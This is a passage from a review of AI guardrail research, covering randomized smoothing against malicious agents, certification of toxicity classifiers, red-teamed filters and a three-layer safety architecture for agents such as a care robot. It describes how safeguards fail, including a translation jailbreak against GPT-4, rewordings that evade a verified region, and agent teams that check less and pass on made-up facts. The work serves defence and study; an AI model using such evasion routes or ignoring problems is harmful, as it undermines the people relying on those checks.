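Dong is second and corresponding author of *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (Hu et al., 2025), which applies smoothing to groups of AI agents. The agents exchange numbers, which avoids the difficulty with text. Ten agents, all running on GPT-3.5-Turbo, stand in a ring. Each starts with a number between 0 and 1 and talks only to its neighbours, and the group must agree on one value. Some agents are malicious and report false numbers.

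The defence has two levels. Before an agent accepts a neighbour's number, it queries the neighbour several times with slightly altered inputs. It then makes its own decision several times using noisy versions of the information it received, discards the most extreme answers and averages the rest. To save queries, each agent starts with a small sample and takes more only if the answers vary a lot.

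Without the defence, the honest agents ended up an average of 0.125 away from where they would have been had nobody lied. The defence cut this gap by about 90%, to 0.013. In a second simulation, ten drones had to fly in formation through an airspace two kilometres square and one kilometre high. Malicious drones broke up the formation without the defence, but the defended group stayed close to its intended shape.

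These results show an improvement, but they are not a certificate. Hu and colleagues prove a theorem with the same radius formula, but they report no noise level, confidence level or radius for any agent in the experiments. The theorem also applies to the most common decision among the noisy samples, whereas the agents act on the average, which can be a different decision. For example, if half of a drone's samples pass a tower on the left and half pass it on the right, the average path leads into the tower.

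A comparison with simpler defences, such as repeating the query without noise, would have helped. It would also help to know how the method deals with an agent that gives the same false information every time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such information can escape detection, and consistency doesn't seem hard for a malicious agent to arrange.

### Small changes and changes of meaning

The main objection to certified guardrails is that a bound on small numerical changes is a poor guide to meaning. Dong's reliability paper relies on the fact that, in the usual image collections, pictures of different things lie well apart, so a small change to a picture of a dog leaves it a picture of a dog. Text has no such gap, so a small change can alter the meaning. "How do I get back into my account?" and "How do I get back into his account?" differ by one word, but a bank should answer them differently.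 An attacker can also change every word of a request and keep its meaning. One attack listed in the position paper got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating English prompts into languages with little training data. The guarantee Dong and colleagues ask for, "within a permissible perturbation limit", would not cover that attack.

A deeper difficulty is that nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". Dalrymple and colleagues, who strongly favour guarantees, ask how one would specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the world, so the specification would need a detailed model of the world, and people would still disagree about some cases. They also rank specifications, on a separate scale from 0 to 7. Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties are at level 3, and the airline agent's check on who owns a ticket is of this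 kind. A policy in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets is at level 2, which fits gpt-oss-safeguard. So even a perfect verification method would have few precise specifications of toxicity or fairness to check a model against.

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, try to avoid this problem by defining harm through examples. Many guardrail classifiers use a large network to turn the text into a vector. A small final part, the head, then multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier flags texts that score above a threshold. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 toxic texts through the network, drew a box around the resulting vectors and treated everything in the box as harmful. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors, so the box should correspond to a range of related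 meanings.

Checking the whole box takes a single calculation, because the lowest score is always at one corner. Suppose the vector has two numbers, x and y, and the classifier flags a text when its score, 2x − y, is above zero. If the toxic texts have x between 1 and 3 and y between 0 and 1.5, the lowest score is at x = 1, y = 1.5. That score is 0.5, so the classifier flags everything in the box, including unseen texts. If we add a toxic text at x = 0.5, y = 0, the classifier flags it too, but the box must extend to x = 0.5 to include it. The lowest score in the box is then −0.5, so the box can no longer be certified.

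The team trained three classifiers, and all three failed this test, both with one box and with several smaller ones. As the example shows, a box can fail even if the classifier catches every text in it. But Kezins and colleagues also found that the classifiers did miss some toxic texts, scoring them 0.07 or less, far below any of the thresholds. A single missed text is enough to make a box around all the texts fail, so running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts would have revealed the same problem.

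Their second method is less strict. It fits one or more bell-shaped distributions to the toxic vectors and calculates how much of the total probability lies on the flagged side of the threshold. They tried a balanced threshold and a cautious one, set low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in a small test set.

| Classifier | Certified share, balanced threshold | Certified share, cautious threshold | Harmless texts wrongly flagged (of 100), balanced | Harmless texts wrongly flagged (of 100), cautious |
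|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 6 | 59 |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 25 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% | 3 | 3 |

BERT got a 100% certificate for catching harm, but it also raised 59 false alarms. A filter that flags everything would get the same certificate, so the result means little without a figure for harmless texts. The Pareto front describes this same trade-off between catching harm and avoiding false alarms. The Llama classifier was by far the most accurate of the three on the test set, but its toxic vectors were so scattered that a single box drawn from most of them contained only 23% of a fresh sample.

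This only partly answers the objection about meaning. The region covers only the kinds of harm in the examples, here toxic language, so it guarantees nothing about self-harm or weapons. Kezins and colleagues also verify only the head, not the network that turns text into vectors, so an attacker can try to find a wording that the network places outside the region. Finally, the percentages describe the fitted cloud, and real prompts may not follow it.

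### Filters with extensive testing and no proof

Anthropic has relied on testing for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters it trains on synthetic examples generated from written rules. It introduced them in 2025 after thousands of hours of red-teaming, in which people try to break the filter. In 2026 it released Constitutional Classifiers++, a more efficient version for everyday use. Kezins and colleagues consider these classifiers the best current defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. They write that both versions held up well under red-teaming, but that neither has a formal guarantee.

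Red-teaming can't give a failure rate the way 3,000 random tests can, because the attackers choose what to try. It does show how well the filter holds up against people determined to beat it. For a bank worried about fraudsters, this is better evidence than a test on ordinary requests that finds no failures, and better than any certificate in the work described here. An outsider more skilled than the testers could still beat the filter, and Dalrymple and colleagues think only a strong guarantee can rule this out.

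Kezins and colleagues found holes in classifiers they trained themselves, which is not evidence that Anthropic's classifiers have holes. Their method requires a classifier's internal weights, so an outsider would need Anthropic's cooperation to try it on the company's classifiers.

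## From one filter to three safety layers for AI agents

The guardrails in Dong's 2024 papers check text. If the bank lets its assistant make payments as well as answer questions, the assistant becomes an LLM agent, and a harmless message can lead to a harmful action. For example, the request "pay my electricity bill" doesn't show whether the customer already paid it yesterday. Dong and his co-authors have since extended their position to agents in two papers on groups of agents that work together and one on a single agent that acts in the world.

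### Groups of agents

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Responsible LLM-empowered Multi-Agent Systems*, call static guardrails insufficient for groups of agents, and cite Dong's own 2024 work as an example. They worry that errors can spread between agents. One agent makes up a fact, another repeats it, and a third takes the repetition as confirmation. A filter that judges each message separately may pass all of these messages.

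Hu and colleagues propose measuring agreement, meaning how well the agents understand one another and how coherently they act. Existing measures include how fast the agents' opinions converge, how much their final answers vary, and trust scores that each agent keeps for its neighbours. A moderator that combines written rules, formal verification and human involvement would use such measures to check the group's results and step in when agents diverge. Hu and colleagues describe this moderator but don't build it.

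Measuring agreement is risky here, because agents that all repeat the same false fact agree perfectly. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that groups can converge on a wrong answer, and warn against majority voting in healthcare, where a minority of experts may be right. But a measure such as the variation in final answers would still give the misled group its best score.

In October 2025, the same nine authors, again with Dong second, published *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025). They divide the moderator's job between AI, which handles routine operation, and people, who handle ethical dilemmas and exceptional cases. They also give people a role at each stage of a system's life, from regulators who set acceptable limits during design to monitors who watch for new patterns after release. They are more positive about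 guardrails than before, and suggest combining them with document retrieval to reduce made-up content. They rate systems from ten application areas, including software development and financial trading, and find that none has safeguards against attack.

Hu and colleagues suggest that one could verify the agents' arguments instead of the models themselves. This is their reply to the objection that nobody can formally verify one large language model, let alone a group of them. In a debate protocol they cite, agents argue against each other and a simple verifier checks only a fixed number of critical steps.

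Later experiments support the diagnosis. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that a single model's good behaviour doesn't automatically carry over to a team of the same models. Diffusion of responsibility seems to be part of the reason, since agents in a team checked less and ignored problems more often. Naming a safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator share a safety specification with the team, but mutual criticism and group chats didn't reliably help. The remedies that worked are encouraging for the idea of a moderator, though they are much simpler than the one Dong's group proposes. The study covered only Anthropic's Claude models.

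In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve different people but share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four simulated settings, the group did worse than a single agent serving everyone. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents share a budget. For food orders, it helped to block agents from ordering until they had read their messages. The safeguard needed, whether a moderator or a few lines of code, may therefore vary between groups.

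### Three checks at three different times

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that one layer of protection can't make even a single agent safe. The nine authors, who include Huang, appear in alphabetical order, so Dong's second place doesn't indicate his share of the work. They call the 2024 guardrails paper the most systematic proposal for a single layer. They accept its case for careful engineering, but say no filter, however well built, has all the information it needs when it has to decide.

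In their account, an agent's run is safe if it passes three tests:

- **Intent.** The plan does what the user wants and breaks no policy. A checker can establish this before the agent acts, from the request, the user's role and the policies.
- **Environment.** Current conditions are among those for which engineers have certified the agent. This takes sensor data. Engineers call the certified conditions the operational design domain, a term familiar from self-driving cars.
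- **Physical execution.** The agent's movements stay within safe limits. Those movements don't exist until the agent is running.

The proof compares pairs of runs. Suppose a robot follows the same plan on two days, but the corridor is closed on one of them. A checker that reads only the plan must give both runs the same verdict, so it gets one wrong. Two runs can also share a plan and an open corridor but differ in whether the robot bumps into someone, and no check completed before the robot moves can distinguish these runs.

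Bensalem and colleagues then ask what happens if a designer merges two of the checks:

1. If the designer merges intent with environment, the checker has to guess the state of the world in advance, or else postpone the check on intent until the robot may have started.
2. If the designer merges environment with execution, the verdict on the environment changes with every movement, and the motor controller has no fixed assumption to rely on.
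3. If the designer merges intent with execution, one check still comes before the run and the other during it, so the merged component works in two stages anyway.

### The care robot's round

Their example is a robot in a home for elderly people. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 15:00, check the residents' hydration and wellbeing, bring water if needed, and avoid disturbing anyone during rest periods. A language model turns these instructions into a plan.

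The **user layer** checks the plan before the robot observes anything. It rejects a plan that leaves out the water, schedules a visit during rest hours without the caregiver's override, or takes the robot through a bathroom with its cameras on. It also confirms that the caregiver has the authority to give the order and sets limits for the later layers, such as a maximum speed and areas to avoid.

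The **operational layer** compares sensor data with the certified conditions. A clinical procedure is under way in Room 15, so the layer blocks that visit and notifies the caregiver. The corridor to Room 12 is dim but acceptable if the robot goes slowly. If conditions get worse, the layer can restrict the plan, hand control to a person or bring the robot to a safe state.

The **functional layer** works while the robot moves. When a resident steps into the corridor, the layer makes the robot wait. As the robot hands over the water, the layer limits the force of the robot's arm with a control barrier function, a formula that changes a command as little as possible to keep a machine within safe limits. In Room 18, somebody has moved the furniture, so the layer sends an updated obstacle map back to a higher layer and the robot gets a new plan.

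Bensalem and colleagues' theory requires the check on intent to use only information from before any observation, but the user layer now has to check the new plan, which depends on what the robot found in Room 18. Agents often replan in this way. The check can still come before the next action, which is probably what matters, but the stages are less neatly ordered than in the proof.

### Contracts between the layers

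Each layer has an assume-guarantee contract, a promise to deliver a property with a stated probability whenever the layer's assumptions hold. The user layer assumes an authorised request and guarantees a plan that visits only permitted rooms and breaks no policy. The operational layer assumes such a plan and guarantees that the robot stays within its certified conditions. The functional layer assumes those conditions and guarantees that the robot avoids collisions and excessive force.

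Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional guarantees hold. The run is safe only if all three do. To get the probability of that, multiply p_U by the probability that the operational guarantee holds given that the user guarantee does, and then by the probability that the functional guarantee holds given both:

P(safe) = p_U · p_O|U · p_F|OU

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds even if the layers' failures are related. The conditional probabilities are hard to measure, though, so a cruder bound is useful. The chance that at least one layer fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, (1 − p_U) + (1 − p_O) + (1 − p_F). Subtracting that sum from 1 gives

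P(safe) ≥ p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

Three layers at 0.99 therefore give a combined probability of at least 0.97. For three layers at 0.6, the lower bound is −0.2, which is useless because every probability is at least zero. Each of those layers fails in 40% of runs, so if the failures are spread across different runs, every run can have at least one failed layer.

Three layers, each at 0.99, together guarantee less than one does because each deals with a different danger and doesn't back up the others. The figure for a single filter looks better only because it leaves out the other dangers.

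For the care robot, Bensalem and colleagues use illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, loosely based on published results. The simple bound is then 0.77, so almost a quarter of the robot's rounds could be unsafe. With assumed conditional probabilities of 0.94 and 0.96, the chain rule gives 0.857. They explain the improvement by supposing that the user layer removes plans that would cause trouble later. Their figures also imply that when the user layer fails, the operational layer fails too in 86% of cases. Both layers succeed in 89.3% of runs (0.95 × 0.94), and the operational layer succeeds in 90% overall. It therefore succeeds in only 0.7% of runs where the user layer fails, out of the 5% where that happens.

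Another of their formulas gives an upper bound, though they mistakenly present it as a better lower bound. It adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together to the simple bound, so it counts a run in which all three layers fail as safe (1 − 3 + 3 = 1). In their table it gives 0.830, above the exact value of 0.826. That exact value also conflicts with the 0.857 from the chain rule, because the two calculations make incompatible assumptions about joint failures. The chain rule and the simple bound are unaffected, but the pairwise formula is unsuitable for certifying a robot.

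### Could one component do all three checks?

Bensalem and colleagues concede in an appendix that a single, powerful enough program could check intent, then environment, then movement. They would count it as a three-layer architecture with hidden boundaries, which outsiders would find harder to audit. They also write there that they don't claim single-layer certification is logically impossible, although their abstract calls it "categorically insufficient".

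The proof therefore shows that an agent needs checks at three times, but not how many components should do them. A single component that worked would not count against the thesis, because they would reclassify it as three layers. The thesis still rules out a filter that approves a plan once and never checks the agent again. It less clearly rules out the 2024 paper's filter, because an agent's language model usually gets new input after each step. A filter on that input could check sensor reports as they arrive, though it would be too slow to stop a moving arm.

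The better argument for separate components is practical. If engineers can test each layer by itself, they can find out which one is weak.

### Agents that only use software

Bensalem and colleagues include agents that act through software tools, but their functional layer deals with collisions, force and speed. The proof also requires some chance that execution goes wrong even when nothing is wrong with the environment. Robots always meet that condition, but a bank transfer may not if the payment system either completes it exactly as instructed or cancels it. In that case, two layers could be enough. An agent that sends emails is more like the robot, because nobody can reliably recall an email.

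Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, give a better idea of what a functional layer for software might be. They reviewed agents for power grids, robots, supercomputers and communication networks, and found that in all four fields a language model plans, but a conventional component that engineers can verify carries out the action. A grid agent, for example, leaves the calculations to a numerical solver. Some supercomputing systems save their state so that they can return to it, or pair every action with another that reverses it. The most credible systems in each field also limit what the agent may do without supervision. The bank could do much the same with payment limits and a way to reverse transfers.

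The review supports using several safeguards, but not specifically three. Al-Refai and colleagues split an agent's work into ten stages and conclude that no single class of mechanism covers them all. In their table, where the ticks reflect their own judgement, the only entry ticked for every stage is a way of testing agents, which can't stop a bad action.

### What tests of agents show

Bensalem and colleagues cite two benchmarks as evidence that text filters aren't enough. On the first, from 2024, none of sixteen agents scored above 60% for safety, and the agents did much worse on safe behaviour (30.4%) than on safe content (68.4%). On the second, more than 84% of attacks succeeded. They admit that the figures "do not constitute proof", and weak filters could explain the failures just as well as missing layers. The sixteen agents are also old by now. A direct test would compare one layer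 with three on the same agent, but the paper has no experiments.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) is relevant to the narrower claim that predictions made before an action can't replace checks during it. The researchers tested guardrails that use a language model to forecast an action's results. In one version, the agent could consult the forecast or ignore it. In the other, the guardrail blocked actions with a bad forecast and made the agent revise them. The table compares this enforced version with using no forecasts. Office-style digital tasks are scored from 0 to 100, and the household figures are the share of simulated tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

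| Model | Digital safety, no forecasts | Digital safety, enforced | Digital completion, no forecasts | Digital completion, enforced | Household, no forecasts | Household, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

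Enforced forecasts made all four models safer on digital tasks, a better result than the paper's title suggests. On household tasks, only Gemini improved. Optional forecasts lowered the digital safety score of two models. Enforced forecasts used about 6.3 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models process, and a rough measure of cost) on digital tasks and about three times as many on household tasks.

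Some of the gain in safety had little to do with foresight, since an agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules. When Zhao and colleagues replaced Qwen's forecasts with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points while its completion score fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, safety reached 90.1 and completion dropped to 13.7.

Zhao and colleagues also tried each of Qwen's actions in a separate copy of the environment first, so the agent learned the real result. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with ordinary forecasts, and violations still occurred later in the run. Forecasts also became less reliable further ahead. These results fit the view that an agent needs checking throughout its run, but they didn't test the three-layer design.

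### Objections and open problems

In reply to objections, Bensalem and colleagues say that training a model to be safe complements contracts, but they doubt it can replace them when somebody needs a certificate. They offer probabilistic guarantees rather than definite ones because language models behave randomly and sensors are noisy. Running three checks in a row takes time, so they limit the design to agents whose planning takes longer than the checking. They have not yet measured the delay.

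The remaining objection is that a layer could be perfectly safe by blocking everything. Their reply is thin, given how much attention the 2024 paper gave to the conflict between safety and usefulness. They point to VeriGuard, a system that stopped nearly all attacks while completing almost as many tasks, and admit they have no theory of the trade-off. The rule-based guardrails that Hong and colleagues tested are further evidence that a well-designed check need not make an agent less useful.

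The biggest open problem is how to estimate the probabilities. Counting failures works for independent tests, but each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. The layers may also fail together if they rely on the same language model. Bensalem and colleagues suggest basing the functional layer on a separate model of the robot's physics, which would help with that layer at least. Whenever the developer replaces the language model, someone has to estimate all the probabilities again. Until these problems are solved, Bensalem and colleagues regard the formulas as a target for certification rather than usable certificates.

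Contracts also need to allow for small violations. Under an ordinary contract, a robot that slightly exceeds its assumed speed loses the whole guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues would like the guarantee to weaken in proportion to the violation. That is feasible for speed and distance, which have a natural scale, but there is no adequate measure of how much two plans differ in meaning. Randomized smoothing has much the same problem with text.

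Finally, the design covers only one agent. The user layer checks requests from a person, but nothing checks messages from other agents. Bensalem and colleagues propose a further layer that would trace each instruction back to a verified human, and they rank this as the most urgent extension once the problems for single agents are solved. It should help against impostors, but it would do less about the danger that Dong's group described in February 2025, because an agent with a valid instruction can still pass on a claim that another agent made up.
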